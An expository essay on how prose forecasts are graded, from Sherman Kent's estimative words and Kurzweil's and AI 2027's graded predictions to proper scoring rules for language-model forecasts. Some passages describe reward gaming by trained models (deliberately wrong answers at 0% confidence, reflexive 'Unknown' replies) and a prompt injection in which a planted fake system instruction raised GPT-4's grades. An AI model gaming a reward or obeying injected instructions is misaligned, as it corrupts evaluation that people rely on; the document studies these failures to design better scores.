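The CIA analyst Sherman Kent tried to remove the guesswork in step 4. His essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) opens with an officer giving a briefing on a reconnaissance photograph. The officer states as fact that there is an airfield, says it is "almost certainly" military, and adds that it is "possible" the other side will build it up into a strategic base. Kent was concerned with the second and third kinds of statement, where the reader has to guess the odds.

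Kent had learned how badly readers guess the odds behind a phrase from a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A State Department official who had read the estimate was startled to hear this, because he had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

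Kent and a colleague proposed fixed meanings:

| Expression | Central value | Margin either side |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Even a reader who follows the table has some latitude, because "probable" covers 63% to 87%. If the event fails to happen, the Brier score can be anything from 0.40 to 0.76, depending on which number the reader picks. Many of Kent's colleagues disliked the scheme, and according to the preface to the CIA's later edition of the essay, his efforts to quantify such judgements did not prevail.

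A later survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Defining these expressions doesn't help much if readers ignore the definitions. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues published an experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages, in which members of the public read sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel defines its terms; for example, "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. Readers nevertheless took the sentences to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

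Official writing standards have not settled how to grade predictions written in prose. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the intelligence profession's norms reflect the views of prestigious insiders, and that agencies adopted these norms without testing whether they work.

### Scoring archived reports

Someone scoring old documents can't ask the writers to add numerical probabilities. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, point out that forecasting research had therefore dealt almost entirely with forecasts that were clear from the start. They have readers infer the probability that the text conveys, then apply the usual measures, such as Brier scores and calibration, to the inferred figures. They demonstrated the method on fourteen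 documents about complex political subjects.

The method scores the text as readers understood it, so an author who meant 65% is scored on 80% if that is what readers infer. Random misreadings also worsen every author's expected score. If the inferred probabilities scatter around the intended one with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the expected Brier score rises by 0.15², or about 0.02. That is twice the gap in the earlier example, where it took 660 questions to tell two forecasters apart. Averaging five independent readers' estimates cuts the penalty to less than 0.005, but it can't remove a bias that all the readers share, such as the pull towards 50% in the climate experiment.

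Fourteen documents are also a smaller sample than they seem, because forecasts in the same document share an author, a date and a subject. If each document had 20 forecasts, with the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the 280 forecasts would carry about as much information as 58 independent ones.

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) used the method to compare experts with a prediction market. Earlier comparisons between experts and crowds had required the experts to give numbers, which is not how they normally communicate and may have put them at a disadvantage. This study took events from the experts' reports, had readers infer the probabilities from the prose, and asked traders in the market to forecast the same events. The market was more accurate, but some of its advantage may have come from readers having to guess the experts' probabilities, while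 the traders stated their own.

David Mandel and Alan Barnes avoided that problem in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014) by working with a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts had attached numbers to their own judgements. They scored 1,514 forecasts from the unit's reports and found that calibration and discrimination were very good. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and easy forecasts were better than hard ones. The main fault was underconfidence, meaning that the analysts kept their probabilities too far from 0% and 100% given how well they could tell what would happen from what wouldn't. They were more underconfident when the subject was difficult or important to policy. Making the probabilities more extreme afterwards corrected much of this.

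This result is the best evidence that forecasts in written reports can be accurate, and it contrasts sharply with the overconfidence of Tetlock's experts. But the two groups answered different questions, so the comparison does not show that intelligence analysts are more skilled. Analysts can achieve good discrimination without much insight if many of their forecasts are easy. The result also does not show what readers learned from the reports, because a policy-maker who saw "likely" without the number might have understood a different probability.

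Economists have scored tone instead of individual claims. The staff of the US Federal Reserve write a narrative to go with their numerical forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation. In *The power of narrative sentiment in economic forecasts* (2023), Steven Sharpe, Nitish Sinha and Christopher Hollrah used a computer to measure how optimistic or pessimistic the wording was, so disagreements between human graders could not affect the result. The tone mostly matched the numbers, but it also predicted errors in the staff's forecasts of growth and unemployment up to four quarters ahead, mainly by signalling the risk of a downturn. Someone who graded only the central figures would have missed this information and underrated the document, although tone alone doesn't show which statement in it was right.

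### Kurzweil's predictions and who graded them

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described life in 2009 in detail. He later reviewed 147 of those predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. The writer Dan Luu, who has scored several futurists, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's summary of the result: 115 correct and 12 more "essentially correct", or 86% accuracy. In an earlier self-assessment, Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct.

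Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports an independent test. Armstrong divided the same chapter into 172 predictions, which volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine directly recruited volunteers rated 42% of the predictions they assessed true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group from the website Youtopia was harsher, rating 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong had first graded ten predictions alone and found five at least partly true, a higher share than either group found.

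| Grader | Share counted as right |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 147 predictions | 86% |
| Nine direct volunteers, 172 predictions | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 172 predictions | 30% |

Kurzweil's lenience about dates explains only a little of the gap. Diamandis says "essentially correct" means off by a year or two, and without the 12 predictions graded that way, the rate is still 78%. More of the gap comes from interpretation. Armstrong noted in *Kurzweil's predictions* that Kurzweil resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Self-serving bias may not be the only cause, since commenters on Armstrong's results suggested that some volunteers may not have known how far certain technologies had spread, and that Kurzweil used words such as "computer" and "typical" more loosely than most people do.

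The totals of 108, 147 and 172 also show that people disagree about what counts as one prediction. If a failed claim has three others that depend on it, one grader may count one miss and another may count four. Splitting a prediction into parts can also raise the forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would remain mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives a score of one out of two even though the second claim required no foresight.

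Armstrong argued that even 30% is much better than chance, because these were specific claims and not yes-or-no questions. That seems reasonable, but nobody has a base rate for such claims, so nobody can say how much better. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) similarly found that the predictions were surprisingly good and the self-assessment very inaccurate.

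Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 34 volunteers graded 105 statements, with 12% rated true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The standard deviation of each prediction's ratings averaged 0.97 points, where 0 would mean full agreement and 2 an even split between "true" and "false". The graders all agreed on only five statements, mostly about lifelike virtual reality, and rated all five false. They disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student without a computer was "rarely an issue". They had all lived through 2019, so they probably disagreed about the meaning of "rarely" more than about the facts.

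An author's own grades can still be useful if readers can see the grading rules. The annual State of AI Report (2026) publishes about ten predictions in each edition and grades them in the next. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. It reports a score of 48% with no credit for partial hits and 57% with half credit. It also publishes its reason for each verdict, so a sceptical reader can regrade the list.

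### The AI 2027 scenario

A forecast is harder to grade when it is written as a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates the development of AI from 2025 until machines far surpass humans in 2027. It mixes exact figures with descriptions of companies and governments. Several people have graded it while the events are still unfolding.

AI Futures Project was the first to grade its own scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) measures how fast reality moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. The quantitative predictions scored about 65%, and most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. AI Futures Project prefers the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing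 power, which it considers less central. That reason is sensible, and the figure is the least flattering of the three, but the choice of average alone moved the result by up to 19 points.

By August the authors had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had also removed some older predictions from the evaluation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those was a clear miss, so the new range does not measure the same thing as the February figure. The update also records a new failure, since the scenario had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026 and the authors see no sign that it has.

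Even a numerical prediction left room for argument. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, up from 72%. Its writers graded this against a best actual score of 74.5%, for the model Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, credits the same model with 80% and calls the forecast remarkably close. The higher figure comes from runs with extra computing, in which the model tries several times and a selection step picks an answer. The scenario did not specify which kind of run would count, so the model made either 19% or 62% of the predicted gain, depending on the score used.

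A prediction can also get a low grade because the forecasters later revised their estimate of the starting point. The authors gave their prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research a grade of only 17%. Responding to a critic at Second Thoughts (2026), one of them said the grade was low mostly because they had since changed their estimate of the level of the speed-up, and less because the speed-up had grown slowly.

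*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by a reader with no ties to *AI 2027*, sorts 53 predictions into six groups. In April it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. It reports that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Counting only confirmed predictions would Give 26%, while leaving out the emerging and untestable ones would give 27 out of 31, or 87%. The tracker also states that most of the predictions about AI capabilities were running behind, which is hard to reconcile with only four in that group unless many of the others were listed as "emerging".

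None of these percentages separates easy claims from hard ones. The AI Futures Project concedes that one passage, on how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when it was published. Predictions for the summer of 2025, written that April, were also much easier than those for 2027. A fairer grading would exclude claims that were already true, report near and distant predictions separately, and compare them with what other forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the public and most AI experts had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. A scenario that predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred may therefore still have been more accurate than most other forecasts.

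The claim that made the scenario famous, a rapid takeoff in 2027, remains open. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, as expecting it in 2027 after all. The same month, Naam argued from OpenAI's internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI could complete was growing much more slowly than the scenario had projected. Good grades on the earlier chapters can't settle that dispute. Graders could keep their eventual verdict honest by using the method of *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), which grades another AI scenario, marks claims whose deadlines have not passed as open, and states in advance what would change each verdict.

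### Fair defences and excuses

Forecasters who are wrong usually have an explanation. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected specialists' predictions about topics such as the future of the Soviet Union and of Quebec, and went back to the specialists once the outcomes were known. Those whose forecasts had failed were more willing to accept arguments that excused the failure, particularly if they had been confident. Some said they had been almost right. Quebec, for example, stayed in Canada after only 50.6% voted against independence in 1995. Others said that only the timing was wrong, or that their analysis was sound but an outside shock had changed the outcome.

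Any of these may be true, so Tetlock also used a stricter test. He asked experts beforehand how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right. The ratio of the two answers, called the likelihood ratio, determined how much the outcome should change their minds. When the outcome favored the rival view, experts changed their minds much less than their own probabilities required.

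A defence of a missed forecast is fair if the forecaster wrote down the relevant condition or margin before the outcome was known, and otherwise it is an excuse, even if it sounds plausible.

| Defence | What the original forecast had to contain |
|---|---|
| "The condition was never met" | An explicit "if" |
| "A shock from outside intervened" | A statement that the forecast excluded such shocks |
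| "Only the timing was off" | A range of dates that includes the actual one |
| "It almost happened" | A numerical margin, or a probability that left room for a miss |
| "Something improbable happened" | A stated probability |
| "It was the safer mistake to make" | A statement that the forecast leaned towards caution |

A margin of error on a forecast's date has to count when grading successes as well as misses. A forecaster who allows three years either side of 2009 has made an easier prediction than one who names the year, and deserves less credit for being right. Kurzweil's predictions were for 2009, so adding a tolerance of a year or two only at grading breaks this rule. For the same reason, anyone who receives "a ceasefire is likely in the coming months" from a language model should ask that day for the date, the conditions and the probability, and save the answer.

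AI 2027 passes the test on one point where critics accused its authors of moving the date. In November 2025 Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated Kokotajlo's later estimates as a retreat. That month the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, because one year can be more likely than any other even if the event will probably come after it. A note added seven months after publication would be weak evidence by itself, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had already given Kokotajlo's median as 2028 when it announced the scenario in April 2025. The defence is fair, but it also means the authors can't claim to have forecast 2027 with any confidence.

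The defence that "only the timing was off" fails the rule, but it can still improve the next forecast. A follow-up to AI 2027 measures how far the scenario has fallen behind and rescales the remaining dates to match. It calculates that, at 75% of the scenario's pace, an "automated coder" will arrive in mid-2027, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Few companies will ever face that choice, so graders will need to agree before mid-2027 on what would count as evidence that such an AI exists.

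## Scoring the answers and reports a model generates

Grading 105 of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 took 34 volunteers. A language model can write that many forecasts in minutes, so researchers who want to score them all have to automate the grading. This works well for answers of a few words, but for longer reports researchers have several partial methods, each of which measures something slightly different.

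### Matching a short answer to the outcome

Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but they give the forecaster a specific possibility to consider. An open question, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025, avoids this but is harder to score, because a grader has to decide whether the reply names the same person as the recorded answer. Exact text matching would reject "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" if the recorded answer were "Geoffrey Hinton". In answer matching, a second language model reads the question, the reply and the recorded answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing.

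A language model needs the recorded answer to grade responses reliably. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that language models grading without it agreed poorly with human graders. Multiple-choice results also agreed poorly with human grading, and models could often pick the right option without seeing the question. Several models changed rank when answer matching, which compares each response with the recorded answer, replaced multiple choice.

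In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues used answer matching to train and test a forecasting model called OpenForecaster. One language model graded during training and a different one graded the final test, so learning the first grader's quirks would not raise OpenForecaster's test score. The two graders agreed on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found them right at least 95% of the time. If each grader marks about 20% of answers as correct, they would agree on 68% by chance, which gives a high Cohen's kappa of about 0.91.

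The grader's remaining errors still affect measured accuracy. A grader that misjudged 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones would score a model with a true accuracy of 20% at 23%. Such errors inflate the scores of weak forecasters, but they matter less when comparing two models scored by the same grader.

### A score for one answer and one probability

OpenForecaster gives its best answer and a probability q that this answer is right. Its score is

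1 − (q − 1)² if the answer matches the outcome, and −q² if it does not.

Higher scores are better here, unlike with the ordinary Brier score. The formula comes from the multi-answer version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all possible answers. Chandak and colleagues treat the forecaster as having given 0% to every answer it did not name. If q is the probability it gave the answer it named, a right answer has a total error of (1 − q)². A wrong answer has an error of q² for the named answer, plus 1 for the true answer, which got 0%. Subtracting each total from 1 gives a score of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

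If the named answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected score is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

This score is highest when q equals p, so a model scores best by reporting its probability honestly. The score is then p², which grows with p, so the model also scores best by giving the most likely answer.

Suppose four people are competing to lead a party, and their true chances are 40% for A, 25% for B, 20% for C and 15% for D.

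| Reply | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| A, with 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| B, with 25% | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| "Unknown", with 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The best possible reply is wrong 60% of the time but would still earn about 16 points over 100 such questions. A forecaster who named A with 90% confidence would be right just as often but lose 9 points.

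The score doesn't account for the forecaster's beliefs about B, C and D. Someone who stated all four probabilities correctly would score 0.285 on average on the full version, because each answer adds the square of its probability. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that assuming 0% for the other answers is technically incorrect, and leave scoring several guesses to future work.

### Using the score to train a model

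Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already used the same score as a training reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring attempts more likely. They write the score as one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of the stated probability.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier part alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The logarithmic score can't simply replace the Brier part, because the expected reward for an honest reply with probability p of being correct would then be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.27 when p is 40%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0, which is better than the honest reply until p reaches about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with bounded proper scores,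 but the logarithmic score is unbounded.

The experiments used factual and mathematical questions, not forecasts. On types of questions absent from the training data, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.40 before training. Training on accuracy alone raised the gap to 0.46, because that reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as an answer the model knew. The combined reward reduced the gap to 0.21, with accuracy at least as good.

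Chandak and colleagues found the same harm in forecasting. When they rewarded only accuracy, the model's average score fell below zero, so it would have done better by stating 0% every time. When they rewarded only the score, the model replied "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. An answer with a 5% chance of being right scores at most 0.0025 on average, so the reward did little to encourage the model to look for one. They then added a further point for a correct answer, which raised the average reward for the 5% answer to 0.0525. The added point doesn't depend on q, so the model still gets the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly. "Unknown" replies fell to about 4%.

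In one experiment, training on 20,000 open questions raised the model's accuracy on a validation set only from 19.3% to 22.4%, but raised its score from −0.009 to 0.086. A model that was right 22.4% of the time and always stated a probability of 22.4% would score 0.05, so the trained model must have given higher probabilities, on average, to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

The final OpenForecaster model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 52,000 open-ended questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions. On 302 new questions about events between May and August 2025, it scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times its size. It also answered correctly more often than the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, though less often than some other large models.

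Even among proper scores, the choice of reward affects the resulting forecaster. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on yes-or-no questions with each of five proper scores as the reward. The Brier and logarithmic rewards both improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to about 0.165. The model trained on the logarithmic score was better calibrated, while the one trained on the Brier score was slightly better at discrimination. The main comparison used one training run for each reward, so these small differences may be due to chance.

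### Where answer matching becomes unreliable

Answer matching works best when the answer is a name or a place. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) tested forecasts of research ideas, which many different papers could partly match. One system made five forecasts for each of 624 periods. At least one of the five was a hit in 54.5% of periods when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, but in only 29.6% when Qwen3.5-9B was. Technical failures of the Qwen judge may explain some of the gap, because they could count as zeros.

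The forecasts in that test were also short, with a median length of four words, and an independent assessment rated them more general than those of the prompted systems. General forecasts are easier to match, so a lenient judge can reward vagueness. *AlphaBet* (2026) avoids this difficulty by computing Brier scores only for questions that supply a list of options, though it applies answer matching to single-answer questions from the forecasting benchmark FutureX.

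Chandak and colleagues left out long forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A page about an election may contain twenty claims, some hedged and some irrelevant, so a grader can't treat it as one answer.

### Breaking a report into points

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, introduced a method that turns a text into a list of points and then scores the points numerically. They developed it for university courses in which students review each other's homework. The instructor reviews the same homework, so a student's review is in effect a forecast of what the instructor will say. The method has four steps:

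1. A language model summarises the instructor's reviews of one assignment into points, such as "the base case of the proof is correct".
2. It marks whether each instructor review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it. These marks are the "state", which plays the part of the outcome. Their frequencies give each point a base rate.
3. It marks the student's review in the same way. These marks are the "report".
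4. A numerical proper score compares the report with the state on each point, and a rule such as averaging combines the results.

The same steps could score election forecasts. The points might include "turnout rises" and "the loser contests the result". The states would come from news accounts, and the base rates from earlier elections.

The scoring rule in step 4 gives little credit for correctly predicting an expected result and more for correctly predicting a surprising one. If a point has a base rate b of 50% or less, a correct "yes" earns 1 and a wrong "no" earns 0. A correct "no" earns 1/2 + b/(2(1 − b)), and a wrong "yes" earns 1/2 − b/(2(1 − b)). Saying nothing about the point always earns 1/2. The table shows the scores when the loser contests 20% of elections.

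| What the report says | Score if the loser contests | Score if not | Average for a writer who knows only the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loser will contest | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| The loser won't contest | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Nothing about it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Wu and Hartline prove that a writer who knows nothing about the particular case gains nothing on average by guessing, even if the language model misreads texts. Such a writer therefore can't raise a report's expected score by padding it with confident claims.

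They also prove that honest reports score best, but this guarantee requires a language model that reads perfectly. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the model read the instructor's reviews correctly and get the student's position on a point wrong less than half the time. Badly chosen points can make the score less useful, but they don't break the guarantee. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) adds that the report must not change the chances of the outcome, a condition that matters for public forecasts.

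The method is hard to use for forecasts mainly because it assumes that, on each point, the writer knows either the truth or only the base rate. This suits homework, where a reviewer has either found the mistake or not, but a forecaster usually knows something in between. Suppose the base rate is 20% and a forecaster believes that this loser has a 30% chance of contesting. Writing "the loser will contest" has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.375, or about 0.56, which is higher than the score for saying nothing. The score therefore rewards forecasters for stating flatly that something will happen when they think it probably won't.

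A version for forecasts would have to convert "likely" into a number and then apply something like the Brier score. Lu and colleagues allow for this in principle and give an example in which "likely correct" means 70%, but their data contained no such hedged statements. Converting the word to a number would also bring back the disagreement about what "likely" means.

### How well these scores match human graders

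Wu and Hartline tested their method on three courses. They ranked the students by the average score it gave their reviews, then measured how well this ranking correlated with the ranking from the instructor's scores, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The most consistent version of the method, which scored only the two topics with the most points, had correlations of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.63.

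Asking GPT-4 directly for a score did better in two of the courses, with 0.84 and 0.73, and worse in the third, with 0.43. When Wu and Hartline compared the rankings with the students' final grades instead, the point-by-point method beat both GPT-4's direct scores and the instructor's own scores in all three courses. This suggests that some of the method's disagreements with the instructor were due to the instructor's errors, although the courses had only 23, 24 and 12 student reviewers.

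Direct scoring was also easy to cheat. When a review contained a false system instruction asking for a slightly higher score, GPT-4's scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The point-by-point method depends more on the quality of the language model. In the two courses where Wu and Hartline also tried the older GPT-3.5, the correlations fell to 0.18 and 0.11.

Lu and colleagues improved the match with the instructor's scores by adjusting how each point is scored. For each point, a computer chooses six numbers, one for each combination of three possible reports and two possible states. It chooses them to bring the total as close as possible to the instructor's scores while keeping the score proper. Points that the instructor cares about, such as whether the algorithm is correct, then count for more than points about clarity.

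The adjusted score correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's scores, compared with 0.29 for the unadjusted version. The 0.29 doesn't contradict the earlier figure of about 0.65, because Lu and colleagues compared individual reviews, while Wu and Hartline compared each student's average over a whole course. Some of the improvement may be overfitting, since each assignment had only about 23 reviews and every point added six adjustable numbers. Matching an instructor's taste is also a different goal from accuracy, and a forecast score fitted to human graders could inherit their outcome bias.

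### Scoring many texts as one forecast

A single generated text is only one draw from the many that the model could have written. Another approach is to generate a batch and score the whole batch against what happened. Weather services have long done this with ensembles, using a measure called the continuous ranked probability score. The energy score, as *Prequential posteriors* (2025) explains, extends that measure from one quantity to several at once. It has two parts:

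score = average distance from the samples to the outcome − half the average distance between the samples.

A lower score is better. Suppose a model writes four accounts of an election. Candidate A wins by 6, 5 and 2 percentage points in three of them and loses by 1 in the fourth. In the real election, A loses by 2. The accounts miss by 8, 7, 4 and 1 points, an average of 5, and any two of them differ by 4 points on average. The score is the average miss minus half the average difference, or 5 − 2 = 3. A second model writes four accounts in which A always wins by 3. Its average miss is also 5, but its accounts don't differ, so it scores 5.

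The first model gets credit for showing that the result was uncertain. Because of the second part of the formula, a model gets the best expected score when its texts vary as much as the possible outcomes do. Without that part, a model would do best by writing the same middling account every time.

The kernel score, which *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) gives in full, has the same form but allows other measures of difference. If the difference is 0 when two texts name the same winner and 1 when they don't, the kernel score is half the multi-category Brier score. A kernel score is proper only with certain measures of difference, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the mathematical condition.

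A small batch of texts can distort the score. Suppose 70% of a model's texts would name A, but a tester estimates this share from ten texts and uses the estimate in the ordinary Brier score. Random variation in the sample then worsens the expected score by 0.7 × 0.3 / 10, or 0.021. *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) shows how to estimate and remove this error when a tester can only sample from the model. For the energy score, the tester only needs to compare each text with the others and not with itself, as in the example above.

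Scoring whole texts is harder than scoring margins of victory because the tester has to define the distance between two texts. Usually, a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. But "A wins narrowly after a recount" may end up closer to "B wins narrowly after a recount" than to "A wins easily", which is a problem for anyone who cares about who wins. The tester also needs a text that describes what happened, and two accurate news reports can be at different distances from the same forecast.

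The mathematics of these scores is therefore more developed than their use on written forecasts. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses a score of this kind to train a language model whose exact probabilities nobody can compute. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) applies kernel scores to generated language, images and sound, and calls wider use of these scores an open challenge.

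### Scoring what readers take from a text

People read a forecast to form their own view of what will happen, and it is possible to score that view instead of the text. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if its texts lead readers to calibrated probabilities. The scoring works as follows:

1. The tester takes a question with a known answer and turns it into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
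2. The model writes the paragraph.
3. A reader sees the question and the paragraph, and gives a probability to each possible answer. The instructions tell the reader to ignore anything they already know about the answer.
4. The paragraph's score is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

Since the logarithmic score is proper, the model's expected score is highest when its text leads the reader to the true probabilities. A confident falsehood lowers the score far more than an honest "I estimate a 30% chance." Nobody has to decide in advance what "likely" means, because the score depends on how readers interpret the word.

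Band and colleagues trained the model Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, they generated many paragraphs on each subject and had another language model combine them into one, using the share of paragraphs that made a claim as the confidence in that claim. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the combined text included both names with those percentages. They then trained Llama to imitate these texts. In the second stage, they trained it further with the score as its reward, using a small neural network in place of the reader.

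Both simulated and human readers formed much better calibrated probabilities from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a version trained only to be factually correct. The trained model was also as accurate or more so. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over from trivia to science and biomedical questions. It also carried over to short biographies of 500 people, which a language model checked claim by claim. The model gained some of its accuracy on the biographies by making less precise claims. A forecaster could do the same, so the questions in step 1 need to cover the details readers care about.

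These questions were about known facts, but a tester could also use the method on future events by writing the questions before the outcome and scoring the readers' answers afterwards. The result would still depend on the readers. If one reader takes "a serious possibility" to mean 20% and another takes it to mean 80%, they can't both get calibrated probabilities from the same text.

Later work has made the confidence in long texts more explicit. *LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to attach a confidence score to each statement it writes. The training does not penalize a false statement if the model gives it a suitably low score. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead estimates how confident a finished answer sounds, adjusts that level to match past accuracy, and has a language model rewrite the answer accordingly. The paper still describes calibration in language as "largely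 unsolved".

### Questions and outcomes that machines record

All these scores depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. In large tests, language models often write the questions and record the outcomes too. Chandak and colleagues had one model write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and a second model rejected those that the article did not clearly settle. More than 40% of the questions the second model then selected contained the answer in their text, so it rewrote or removed them. Only 7% of the original questions passed all the checks. Another model that could see the source articles gave the recorded answer to 95% of the remaining questions, so up to about 5% may have been faulty.

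*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process on real future events. In autumn 2025, AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and from written explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. Other agents checked each question for quality, clarity and whether an agent could resolve it. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained. In January 2026, three agents looked up the answer to each one, and a fourth was added for the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

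A human expert then checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found three that should have been annulled. Assuming beforehand that every error rate was equally likely, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of all the questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%), and so claim that about 96% are sound. The forecasting platform Metaculus, where people write the questions, has annulled about 8%. Other experts judged the wording of 149 of the generated questions and considered 12 (8%) ambiguous or otherwise flawed, so the 96% figure may be somewhat too high.

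The expert also found four errors in the recorded outcomes. Two questions had the wrong answer, and two should have been annulled. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

Even a small, constant error rate can reverse a ranking based on the logarithmic score. If each outcome has a chance e of being the wrong way round in the record, an event with a true probability p appears as "yes" with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. A forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing this number instead of p. (The limits of 9% and 91% mentioned earlier for a 5% error rate apply to a cruder strategy, which replaces all extreme probabilities with a single cap.)

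Suppose 2% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, as in the expert's sample, and every event has a true probability of 99.9%. One forecaster correctly says 99.9% and the other says 98%.

| Probability stated | Log score, correct records | Log score, 2% wrong | Brier score, correct records | Brier score, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | −0.008 | −0.146 | 0.0010 | 0.0209 |
| 98% | −0.024 | −0.102 | 0.0014 | 0.0205 |

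With correct records, the first forecaster does better on both scores. With 2% of the records wrong, the second does better on both, but the gap is 0.0004 in the Brier score and 0.044 in the logarithmic score. The logarithmic gap is larger because a single wrong record gives the first forecaster a penalty of 6.9, which would be even higher at 99.99%, whereas a Brier score can never exceed 1. Turtel and colleagues kept every probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the logarithmic penalty on any one question to 6.9 but doesn't remove the advantage of hedging.

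A tester who knew e could correct for it. For a recorded "yes", the tester would replace the ordinary score S(yes) with ((1 − e)S(yes) − e·S(no)) / (1 − 2e), and for a recorded "no" would use the same formula with S(yes) and S(no) swapped. On average the corrected score equals the score under the true outcome, so honest forecasts again get the best expected score. But a check of 100 questions gives only a rough estimate of e.

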